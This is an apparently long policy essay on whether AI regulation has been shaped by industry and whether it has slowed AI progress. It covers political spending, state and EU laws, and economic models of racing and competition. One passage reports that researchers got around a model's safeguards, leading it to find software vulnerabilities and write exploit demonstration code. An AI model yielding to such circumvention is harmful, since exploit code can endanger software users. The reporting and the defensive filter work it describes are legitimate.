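Both networks are built around super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state AI laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest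 donors. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave millions to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that none of the money went to elections.

The biggest fight between them was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Bores was the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. According to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025), the bill would have made AI companies publish safety plans and report major incidents, and would have barred the release of "high-risk models". Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent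 about $15 million supporting him.

Bores lost in June, so the side that spent about half as much got the result it wanted. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is a poor sign of what voters thought about regulation. The race also hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI employees objected strongly, and Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million.

NDTV Profit reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won in November, or 85 percent, with two races still uncalled. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, or 59 percent. Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and Public First, by its own figures, more than $63 million, for a total of more than $117 million. The writer Molly White, who runs a tracker of technology money in politics, counted only $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Part of the gap is spending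 on other races, such as the $2 million or more that Leading the Future put into the Florida governor's race.

The win rates are weak evidence of either group's influence, because Leading the Future gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats. If a group backs 48 candidates who each have a 90 percent chance of winning without its help, about 43 should win even if its money has no effect. To measure the group's effect, we would need to know how the same candidates would have done without it. Public First's win rate may be lower only because it chose harder races.

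Contested races are more informative, but there were few of them. In late October, Sledge found that the AI groups had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest such bet was on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Stan put the spending at $4.8 million, and NDTV Profit put it at more than $4.1 million. Graham lost a heavily Republican state to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". We cannot tell from one surprising result whether the money helped or hurt her. In the closest races, most Republicans whom either network supported lost, so the party's difficulties probably mattered more than AI money did.

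Spending on a safe seat may still gain a donor access to the winner, but it does not reliably buy agreement. Leading the Future spent heavily on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI regulations that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, another of its top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails on AI after winning a House seat in Utah. We would learn more about influence from how the winners vote on AI bills, and from which bills never reach a vote, than from how many of the group's candidates won.

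### Do AI companies want barriers against competitors?

Stigler's theory suggests that AI companies would lobby for regulatory moats, meaning rules that keep out new rivals. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, disagrees. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, he claims that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for such rules in recent decades.

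He gives little support for this. A footnote cites an article by the legal scholar Lina Khan about how Amazon grew by planning around existing antitrust law. One company's success under existing law doesn't show how often technology companies have asked for new barriers.

The interviews by Wei and colleagues support Ball somewhat better. Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted that it was happening. One said that developers were not seeking protection from competition because they had yet to turn AI into a successful business. That reason is weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models very widely. The other thought that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model costs a billion dollars. This is still a good reason for frontier developers, but a weaker one for smaller companies, since paperwork could ruin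 a start-up that adapts an open-weight model for hospitals.

The bill whose sponsor Public First spent so much to elect would have given Anthropic little protection from competitors, even though the company's support for regulation might look like an attempt to get it. Publishing a safety plan costs little compared with training a frontier model, and the bill's ban on releasing high-risk models could have applied to Anthropic's own. A ban on publishing model parameters would be more effective at protecting companies that sell access to their models from competitors who give theirs away. Whether such a ban counted as regulatory capture would depend on how dangerous the published models were.

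Ball is probably right that barriers to entry are not the industry's main demand, but he would be wrong to claim that companies have no interest in rules that burden their rivals. What they want depends on their business. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed state AI laws, arguing that a patchwork of them would be hard to comply with. Nvidia wanted permission to sell its most advanced chips in China. People within the same company also disagree. OpenAI employees, for example, objected to Brockman's donations.

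Taken together, the trade associations, the lobbying on model releases and Leading the Future push mostly for fewer or lighter rules, which points to rule-weakening capture. Public First, which spent $63 million, pushes the other way. Infobae quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying that "all the money" is on the side of no regulation and no accountability, but Public First's spending shows that this is wrong. Public First isn't hostile to AI, and NDTV Profit describes both it and Leading the Future as "unabashed promoters" of the technology.

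Even if both sides spent equally, the side trying to block a federal law would have an advantage, because a bill has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a presidential veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. This helps companies that want no federal rules on AI. It also protects state AI laws, because Leading the Future would need the same 60 votes to pass a federal law overriding them.

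## Have rules shaped by the industry changed the pace so far?

Rules shaped by the industry have probably not changed the pace much so far. The AI laws that American states and the European Union have passed since 2024 mostly require developers to publish documents, report incidents and hire auditors, and a developer can do all of this while it trains its next model. Clauses that could have held a model back tended to be removed before enactment. The US government did stop a release in June 2026, but it used export controls instead of an AI law, and the stop lasted less than three weeks.

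### California's two attempts

California's SB 1047 is the best-documented case, because both its drafts and companies' letters about them survive. An early version, which the Senate Judiciary Committee summarised, would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department. The division would have received yearly certifications from developers, issued safety standards and advised the Attorney General on violations.

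Andreessen Horowitz wrote to Senator Scott Wiener that his California AI bill would hinder innovation and investment. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Anthropic asked for changes instead. In a letter of July 23, 2024, headed "support if amended", it proposed holding companies responsible for catastrophes they cause and removing the provisions for enforcement before any harm occurs, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported.

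*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written by Nathan Calvin for an advocacy group that supported the bill, lists the changes Wiener made in August. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill and gave its main tasks to an existing agency. They allowed the state to seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. They also required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance".

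Another amendment mattered more for the pace of AI. It required developers to record their tests before release, instead of describing the specific tests they planned before training began. A disagreement about test design could therefore no longer hold up a training run.

Some changes made the bill stricter. The final version required developers to publish redacted copies of their safety protocols and audit reports, and required auditors to follow binding rules. It also started outside audits in 2026, rather than 2028 as in the draft that the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed.

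The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down fully, and adopt a written safety protocol. A company could probably have reused most of this work for later models, so any delay would have been mostly a one-off. Companies could have avoided that delay too by preparing during an earlier project.

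The bill also banned developers from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The ban covered any use beyond training or evaluating the model. On a plain reading, a company could not have used such a model internally to build the next one, even if it never released it to customers. The clause is therefore much more relevant to the pace of development than a ban on sales alone.

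Even so, the bill required no licence and set no fixed waiting period. The developer would have judged the risk itself, and an Attorney General who disagreed could have gone to court. For a model trained with $500 million of compute, the largest penalty for a first violation would have been $50 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. According to his office, Senator Scott Wiener said the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

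A year later the legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office, the bill followed the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom had convened. It requires the largest developers to disclose their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. KQED reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse the bill and that it still had opponents. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

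SB 53 does not ban the release of dangerous models. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards for developers' disclosures and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Developers choose what their protocols promise but must follow the ones they publish, so a company that promises a three-week test before each release must run it. They have 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours under SB 1047.

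### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act lost a similar clause, a ban on releasing high-risk models. The ban was still in the bill in November 2025, but *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes an enacted law much like SB 53, with published safety frameworks and incident reports. The industry-backed network Leading the Future wants federal law to override such state laws. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it cannot yet have slowed AI development.

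Illinois' SB 315 goes a little further by requiring frontier developers to hire independent auditors. An audit could delay a release if the developer needed a favourable report first, but Ramzanali and Lenhart mention no such condition. If the auditor reviews the company's procedures once a year while training and releases continue, the audit mainly takes up money and staff time. The Illinois requirement has also not yet taken effect, nor has California's plan to designate and oversee outside organisations that verify AI risks.

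### The European rules and their delay

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no separate duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during negotiations, while companies pressed for a higher compute threshold and wider exemptions but did not get everything they wanted. The final Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold, and open-weight models above that level are not exempt from the extra duties.

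Those duties include testing the model, reducing serious risks, securing it and reporting incidents. A developer must notify the Commission about such a model but does not need its approval. The duties began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them, including by fining a developer or ordering it to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. This law gives a regulator the clearest standing power over a frontier model of any discussed here, though a company can keep training and selling elsewhere while it argues with the Commission.

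In 2026 the EU passed an amending law that postponed part of the AI Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems, meaning AI used in sensitive settings such as hiring or medical devices, moved to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay therefore mainly affects deployment, for example by giving hospital suppliers more time to comply. It does very little for developers training larger general-purpose models, because the high-risk rules were not holding up that training.

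### Preemption and the White House accord

AI companies and their investors have also asked Congress to override state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

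Later proposals would override state laws in exchange for federal requirements. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a draft bill that Anthropic privately shared with lawmakers and that leaked in late 2026. It would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. It set such a high standard for blocking a dangerous model that critics doubted anyone would ever use the power. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the bill.

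The FRONTIER Act, a House bill with sponsors from both parties, may be moving in the opposite direction after the Democrats' victory in the midterms. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. This targets the internal work most likely to speed up AI, but disclosure alone would not stop that work.

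Federal preemption would have had little effect on the pace so far even if the industry had won it, because the state laws in force contain little that could delay a model. It could matter much more later. For example, it could prevent a state from reviving SB 1047's ban.

In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a self-regulatory body for AI modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the proposal, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart add that FINRA works only because it enforces laws that Congress passed and answers to a government agency.

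The White House accord that followed in September has neither feature. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though companies may take their promises seriously, and an auditor's warning might persuade a board to postpone a release.

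### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

The June 2026 case is different because a government did stop a release. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence.

Three days later, Anthropic received an export control directive. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer. Its older models stayed available.

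The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

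On June 26 the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable returned to the public on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but interrupts harmless coding work more often. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that the company also agreed to work with the government on standards for future models.

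The episode shows that the American government can get a frontier model off the market within hours, and it may not need a formal order. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*, reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming GPT-5.6 model to a few approved partners. OpenAI complied but objected to such a process as a "long-term default".

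The legal basis of this power is much less certain. Ghaffary and Eastland note that the directive raised questions about whether export controls can regulate access to AI models. Anthropic obeyed and negotiated, so no court ruled on the question. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

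A government could cause a longer delay than the 18 days this dispute took to resolve. The complaint here was narrow, and the company could answer it with a new filter. If officials had objected to the model's abilities as a whole, perhaps no filter would have satisfied them. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

The June directive restricted access to models but did not cover training runs, so it would not have halted training even if it had halted deployments. It probably disrupted some research, since Anthropic's foreign employees could not use the company's best models, but neither Anthropic nor the news reports estimated how much. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*, reports fears among critics and observers that, over time, investors might doubt that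 American AI companies were a safe investment and Chinese-born researchers might return to China.

In the settlement, Anthropic also promised the government early access to important models, dedicated staff, and "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research. These commitments keep taking engineers and computers away from building the next model, although the company may have wanted to do some of this work anyway.

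The case doesn't fit easily into either kind of capture. The order hurt a leading developer, and neither Gold nor Anthropic reports that Amazon asked for it. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. If that was the company's strategy, it backfired badly in June. The quick settlement could mean that officials were satisfied or that they gave way to a powerful company, and the public documents fit both explanations.

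Anthropic's position also shifted. In an August 2024 letter about SB 1047, Anthropic (2024) called the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm "a vector for overreach". In June 2026 it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair statutory process. SB 1047 would have provided something close to such a process, with written standards and a judge.

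### The capability trend

The research organisation Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows the best scores alongside the rules of the time. The scores come from Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra.

| Date | Leading model | Score | Rules on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
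| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | No dedicated duties in force |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.3 | SB 1047 vetoed; EU duties not yet in force |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | EU enforcement and SB 53 in force; June suspension over |

Epoch estimates recent growth at 14 to 15 points a year. The best score rose by 17 points in the roughly 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 points a year. Progress therefore did not visibly slow after the first binding duties began.

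The June suspension could not have shown up in the index. At 15 points a year, stopping all frontier progress for 19 days would hold the index back by about 0.8 points, and the suspension stopped far less than that. Two editions of Epoch's tables differ by 0.4 points on the score of one model, o1. New models also arrive at irregular intervals, so a gap of a few weeks is normal. A three-month halt would hold the index back by nearly 4 points and should be easier to see.

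Hardly any regulation capable of slowing AI has been in force, so the steady trend does not show that regulation has no effect. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission had held its enforcement powers for only about a month when GPT-6 Astra came out. Epoch also finds that progress sped up after April 2024, but this cannot be credited to deregulation, because there were no binding duties on frontier models just before or just after that date.

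Investment rose at the same time, which could hide a slowdown caused by the rules. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) put the four companies' planned capital spending 77 percent above the previous year's. As a hypothetical example, suppose the extra money would have raised growth in the index from 15 points a year to 18, but new rules took 3 points away. The index would still grow by 15 points a year, and the rules would appear to have had no effect. Companies also paused some of their own training in 2026, which makes the effect of the rules even harder to isolate.

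To separate these influences, we would want to look at similar developers that the rules did not cover, but there are none. The leading American companies all do business in California, and nearly all sell in Europe. Chinese developers face different rules, but they make a poor comparison because American limits on chip exports also affect how fast they can work.

The wording of the laws is better evidence than the trend. None of the state laws requires a developer to wait before training or release, and the European rules don't require prior approval. A company can therefore comply without losing time if it starts early enough. Compliance may still take engineers' time. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic voluntarily moved staff from other teams to double the number working on its cybersecurity safeguards. A law that required similar effort could slow other research without delaying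 any release.

### Did the industry make the rules weak?

Weak rules could have left the pace of AI development unchanged no matter who made them weak. Showing that the industry was responsible for their weakness requires separate evidence, which is better for some rules than for others.

The evidence of industry influence is strongest for the August amendments to SB 1047. Anthropic asked for less enforcement before harm occurs, and the next draft had less. The Los Angeles Times reported that Wiener said his amendments took the company's concerns into account. Anthropic's second letter called the remaining pre-harm enforcement "substantially narrower". Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) shows that Anthropic did not get everything it wanted, since some of the abolished division's powers had moved to another agency.

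This is good evidence of influence, but whether it was capture depends on whether the changes harmed the public. A fine after a catastrophe comes too late for the victims, which is a reason to want earlier enforcement. But the science of testing AI was immature in 2024, and regulators might have punished companies for departing from standards that later proved useless. Calvin, who supported the bill, presented the amendments as improvements that still protected safety.

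The cause of the veto is less clear. The AI Now Institute argues that Newsom gave in to immense pressure after large parts of the industry fought the bill hard. But politicians also opposed the bill. Eight Democratic members of Congress told Newsom that they feared for California's "innovation economy". House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote again after the August amendments, welcoming the changes but still finding "substantial problems" with the bill. Companies may have influenced these legislators too, though the letters do not show that they did.

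Newsom's explanation only partly matches what the companies wanted. Like them, he worried about hampering innovation, but he also complained that the bill left out smaller models, which few of its corporate opponents would have wanted to add. He later signed SB 53, which also uses a compute threshold, and this casts some doubt on his second reason. The bills differed more in the duties they imposed, since SB 53 did not ban dangerous models or require outside audits. The duties were therefore probably a larger obstacle than the threshold. He might have objected to them because of lobbying, the expert group's advice, or a sincere belief that they were premature.

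The evidence is weaker for the other rules. New York's bill lost its release ban after the industry opposed it, but that sequence only suggests that the opposition was the cause. The AI Now Institute itself attributes Europe's turn toward deregulation partly to right-wing election gains, security concerns and pressure from the Trump administration. Trump also had his own reasons to prefer a voluntary accord, since he had promised never to "stifle" AI.

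Even if we could prove that lobbying removed a clause, we would not know how much faster AI advanced as a result. SB 1047's ban would have delayed a model only if its developer or a court had found the risk unreasonable, and even then the developer might have fixed the problem in a few weeks, as Anthropic did with Fable. But a ban that kept a model out of internal use for six months could also have slowed work on its successor. The bill never took effect, so no developer or court had to decide whether a model's risk was unreasonable.

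## Do leading developers slow down when new rivals are kept out?

Regulatory capture that keeps new companies out could slow AI even if no rule delayed a leading developer, because a company with fewer rivals may have less reason to hurry. This would happen only if the rules actually kept companies out and the leaders would otherwise have worried about those companies.

### The cost of compliance

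Rules can keep companies out because much of the cost of compliance is the same for large and small companies. For example, a rule that cost every developer $10 million a year would take up 0.1 percent of a $10 billion budget but 10 percent of a $100 million budget. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, made this argument to a US House subcommittee in *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape* (Chilson, 2025). He called overregulation the biggest threat to competition in AI.

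Published estimates for frontier models are much lower than $10 million. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated what one draft of the European AI Act would cost developers of general-purpose models. It assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for at least three months, an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. The total was about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, or 1.34 percent of a €61 million investment. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, it was about €1.4 million, or 0.07 percent of €2 billion. The second investment is 33 times the first, but the compliance cost is only about 70 percent higher. Chilson is therefore right that smaller developers bear a heavier burden, although it is light even for them.

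The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and it made these estimates before anyone had written technical standards for the draft. It counted salaries and fees but not income lost to a delayed release. On the other hand, it chose the most demanding version then under negotiation.

*How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, from the free-market think tank AEI, calls official estimates of compliance costs "notoriously unreliable". Its author asked chatbots to act as compliance officers facing a California privacy rule. Claude and Grok estimated that the first year's work would take 400 to 580 hours, compared with the official 120. These are chatbots' guesses, not measurements, and they concern a privacy rule rather than a frontier AI rule. But if The Future Society's estimates were also too low by a factor of five, its shares would rise to 6.7 percent for the smaller model and 0.35 percent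 for the larger one, which might deter some newcomers but no leading developer.

Training costs keep out far more companies than compliance does. Cottier and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of computing for the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Developing a frontier model already cost more than $100 million, and they warned that only the largest companies and governments might afford future ones. At that growth rate, a $100 million budget would reach about $1.4 billion in three years, and our $10 million rule would fall from 10 percent of the budget to 0.7 percent.

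Legislators have also exempted small companies from most of the cost. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that about five to eight companies qualify. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) notes that neither SB 53 nor the version of New York's RAISE Act it reviewed applies to small developers. The $10 million rule would cost a company that has just crossed the $500 million line 2 percent of its revenue, so a newcomer could probably afford the rule by the time it applied.

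*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes a similar point about safety cases, a more demanding requirement. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. If the requirement covers only a few developers, those developers will have the money to meet it.

Compute thresholds protect newcomers less reliably than revenue thresholds. A start-up with no customers but $1 billion from investors could train a model large enough to fall under the rule, though $10 million would be only 1 percent of its funds. A fixed compute threshold will also reach smaller companies as computing gets cheaper, unless legislators raise it. An incumbent that wanted to shut out start-ups would have good reason to lobby against exemptions for companies below a threshold, so a campaign to remove them would be a sign of capture that restricts entry.

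### Does a sheltered company innovate less?

Economists have long disagreed about whether a company innovates less when it has no competitors. In 1962, Kenneth Arrow compared what the same invention is worth to a monopolist and to a newcomer. If a monopolist earns $10 billion a year from its current AI model and would earn $14 billion from a better one, the better model adds only $4 billion, because it replaces a product that was already selling. A newcomer whose model displaced the old one completely would gain the full $14 billion. Economists call this the *replacement effect*. It weakens a sheltered monopolist's incentive to innovate but doesn't eliminate it.

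Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that a monopolist has more to gain than a newcomer from developing a better model if the newcomer might otherwise develop it. Suppose the monopolist would earn $14 billion a year if it developed the model first. If the newcomer developed it instead, the two companies would compete, with the monopolist earning $5 billion a year and the newcomer $6 billion. Developing the model first is therefore worth 14 − 5 = $9 billion a year to the monopolist but only $6 billion to the newcomer. The monopolist gains more because two competitors usually earn less between them than one monopolist would.

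Gilbert and Newbery assumed that whoever spent more would get the invention. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that when success is uncertain and the new product would largely displace the old one, the monopolist invests less than its challenger. Success in frontier AI research is uncertain, so Arrow's effect may be the stronger in this industry.

Both arguments imply that a monopolist gains less from a better model if a law removes the threat of a new rival. In the example, a licence that keeps the newcomer out for good cuts that gain from $9 billion a year to $4 billion.

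AT&T, the former American telephone monopoly, shows how a company sheltered from competition can invent products and then withhold them. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) recounts that the company's laboratory, Bell Labs, did groundbreaking research partly because monopoly profits paid for it. Yet AT&T chose not to release the answering machine and the speakerphone, fearing that they would undermine its business. The case is stronger evidence that the monopoly delayed deployment than that it slowed development.

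In 2005, Philippe Aghion and four colleagues published *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship*, a study of 311 British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition by how thin profit margins were, and innovation by patents, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited often. Innovation rose with competition up to a point, then fell as competition increased further.

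In this explanation, the effect of competition depends on how close the competitors are. When two companies are level, tougher competition reduces the profit from staying level, so each tries harder to get ahead. When one company is far behind, tougher competition reduces what it can earn by catching up, and it may give up. More competition therefore speeds up innovation in industries with close rivals and can slow it where one company is far ahead.

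Later studies cast doubt on the curve. Juan Correa found in 2012 that competition and innovation rose together in the British data until the early 1980s, but he found no clear link after that. A year later, Aamir Hashmi reported a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers. The curve is therefore a poor basis for predicting how a given drop in competition would affect AI, though the distinction between close and distant rivals is still useful.

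### A simple race

The number of companies can affect the pace even if nobody's motivation changes, because fewer companies make fewer attempts. Suppose five companies are trying to build a certain kind of AI, and each succeeds at a rate of 0.2 a year. One company working alone would need five years on average. If the rates stay constant and the companies succeed or fail independently, the combined rate for all five is 1.0 a year, so the first success comes after one year on average.

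| Companies in the race | Combined rate per year | Average wait for the first success |
|---|---|---|
| Five, each at 0.2 | 1.0 | 1 year |
| Two, each at 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.5 years |
| Two, each at 0.5 after taking over the others' resources | 1.0 | 1 year |
| Two, each at 0.32 after taking over the others' resources, with diminishing returns | 0.63 | 1.6 years |
| Four leaders at 0.24 and ten start-ups at 0.004 | 1.0 | 1 year |
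| The four leaders alone | 0.96 | 1.04 years |

The second and third rows differ only in what happens to the chips, money and staff of the three companies that leave. The wait more than doubles if these resources go unused, but doesn't change if the two remaining companies use them just as productively.

However, doubling a company's resources may not double its rate of success. Gan (2026) assumes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that a developer needs four times as much research compute to double its pace. Under that assumption, 2.5 times the resources would raise each company's rate from 0.2 only to about 0.32, as in the fourth row. But if success required one enormous training run that none of the five could afford alone, combining their resources would bring success sooner.

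The last two rows are closest to what a licence for AI developers would probably do. The licence would exclude the ten start-ups but not the leaders, which delays the first success by about 15 days. To slow the race noticeably, a rule would have to exclude companies that contribute a large part of the combined rate.

The assumption that the companies succeed or fail independently is probably wrong too. If all five use the same method and it does not work, they will fail together, so losing three of them does less harm than the table indicates. Excluding a company that uses a different method could do more harm than you would expect from its small budget. Corrigan argues that American developers concentrated for years on ever-larger language models and risked becoming a "digital monoculture". He also cites research finding that large firms spend more on research but use the money less efficiently,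 and that smaller firms are more likely to create products that disrupt a market.

### Racing and safety

In the simple race, companies always work as fast as they can. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which companies can choose to be more careful at the risk of losing. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

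In the version where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But if the team would have won anyway, which has a 1/*n* chance, the cut only adds to the risk of disaster. A team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, so *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

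With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams would choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams would choose 0.2. The probability of disaster is therefore 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Each of the five has less to lose by taking more risk, because it would probably not have won anyway.

Adding teams does not always increase the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. With enmity between teams (*e*) at 0.5 and maximum capability (μ) at 6, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a risk of disaster of about 2.1 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five.

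In most versions of the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, teams with fewer rivals take more precautions. Precautions usually take time, so removing a team might delay development. The model doesn't include calendar time, so we cannot use it to estimate how many months the delay would last.

Gan applies this idea to the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, developers decide how much of their compute to spend on making their AI more capable. Finishing earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but faster research raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out every developer's prospects.

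| Developers | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The middle row is an input to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that three developers would behave as in the scenario. The other rows are the model's predictions for different numbers of developers.

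Developers in the model slow down only if a month's delay reduces the danger by enough. Gan's formula for the necessary reduction is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, κ is how much an early finish improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. For three developers, this comes to 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. It is 5.0 percent for two developers and 10.6 percent for four. The figure rises with more developers because each one bears a smaller share of the danger it creates and has more rivals to take the prize from.

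The difference of almost ten months between two developers and three depends on several doubtful assumptions, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that excluding a rival slows the others. Gan assumes that every developer keeps its own compute, so if one leaves, its chips go unused, as in the second row of the simple race. Gan also assumes that total danger does not depend on the number of developers, provided they all work at the same speed. If every developer instead adds a fixed amount of danger, each may do less research as the number of developers grows.

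The result also depends on how likely developers think a catastrophe is. If the assumed probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, no strength of competition makes Gan's model reproduce the scenario's 50 percent research share. Companies whose leaders think a catastrophe is very unlikely would have little reason to slow down, even without a rival.

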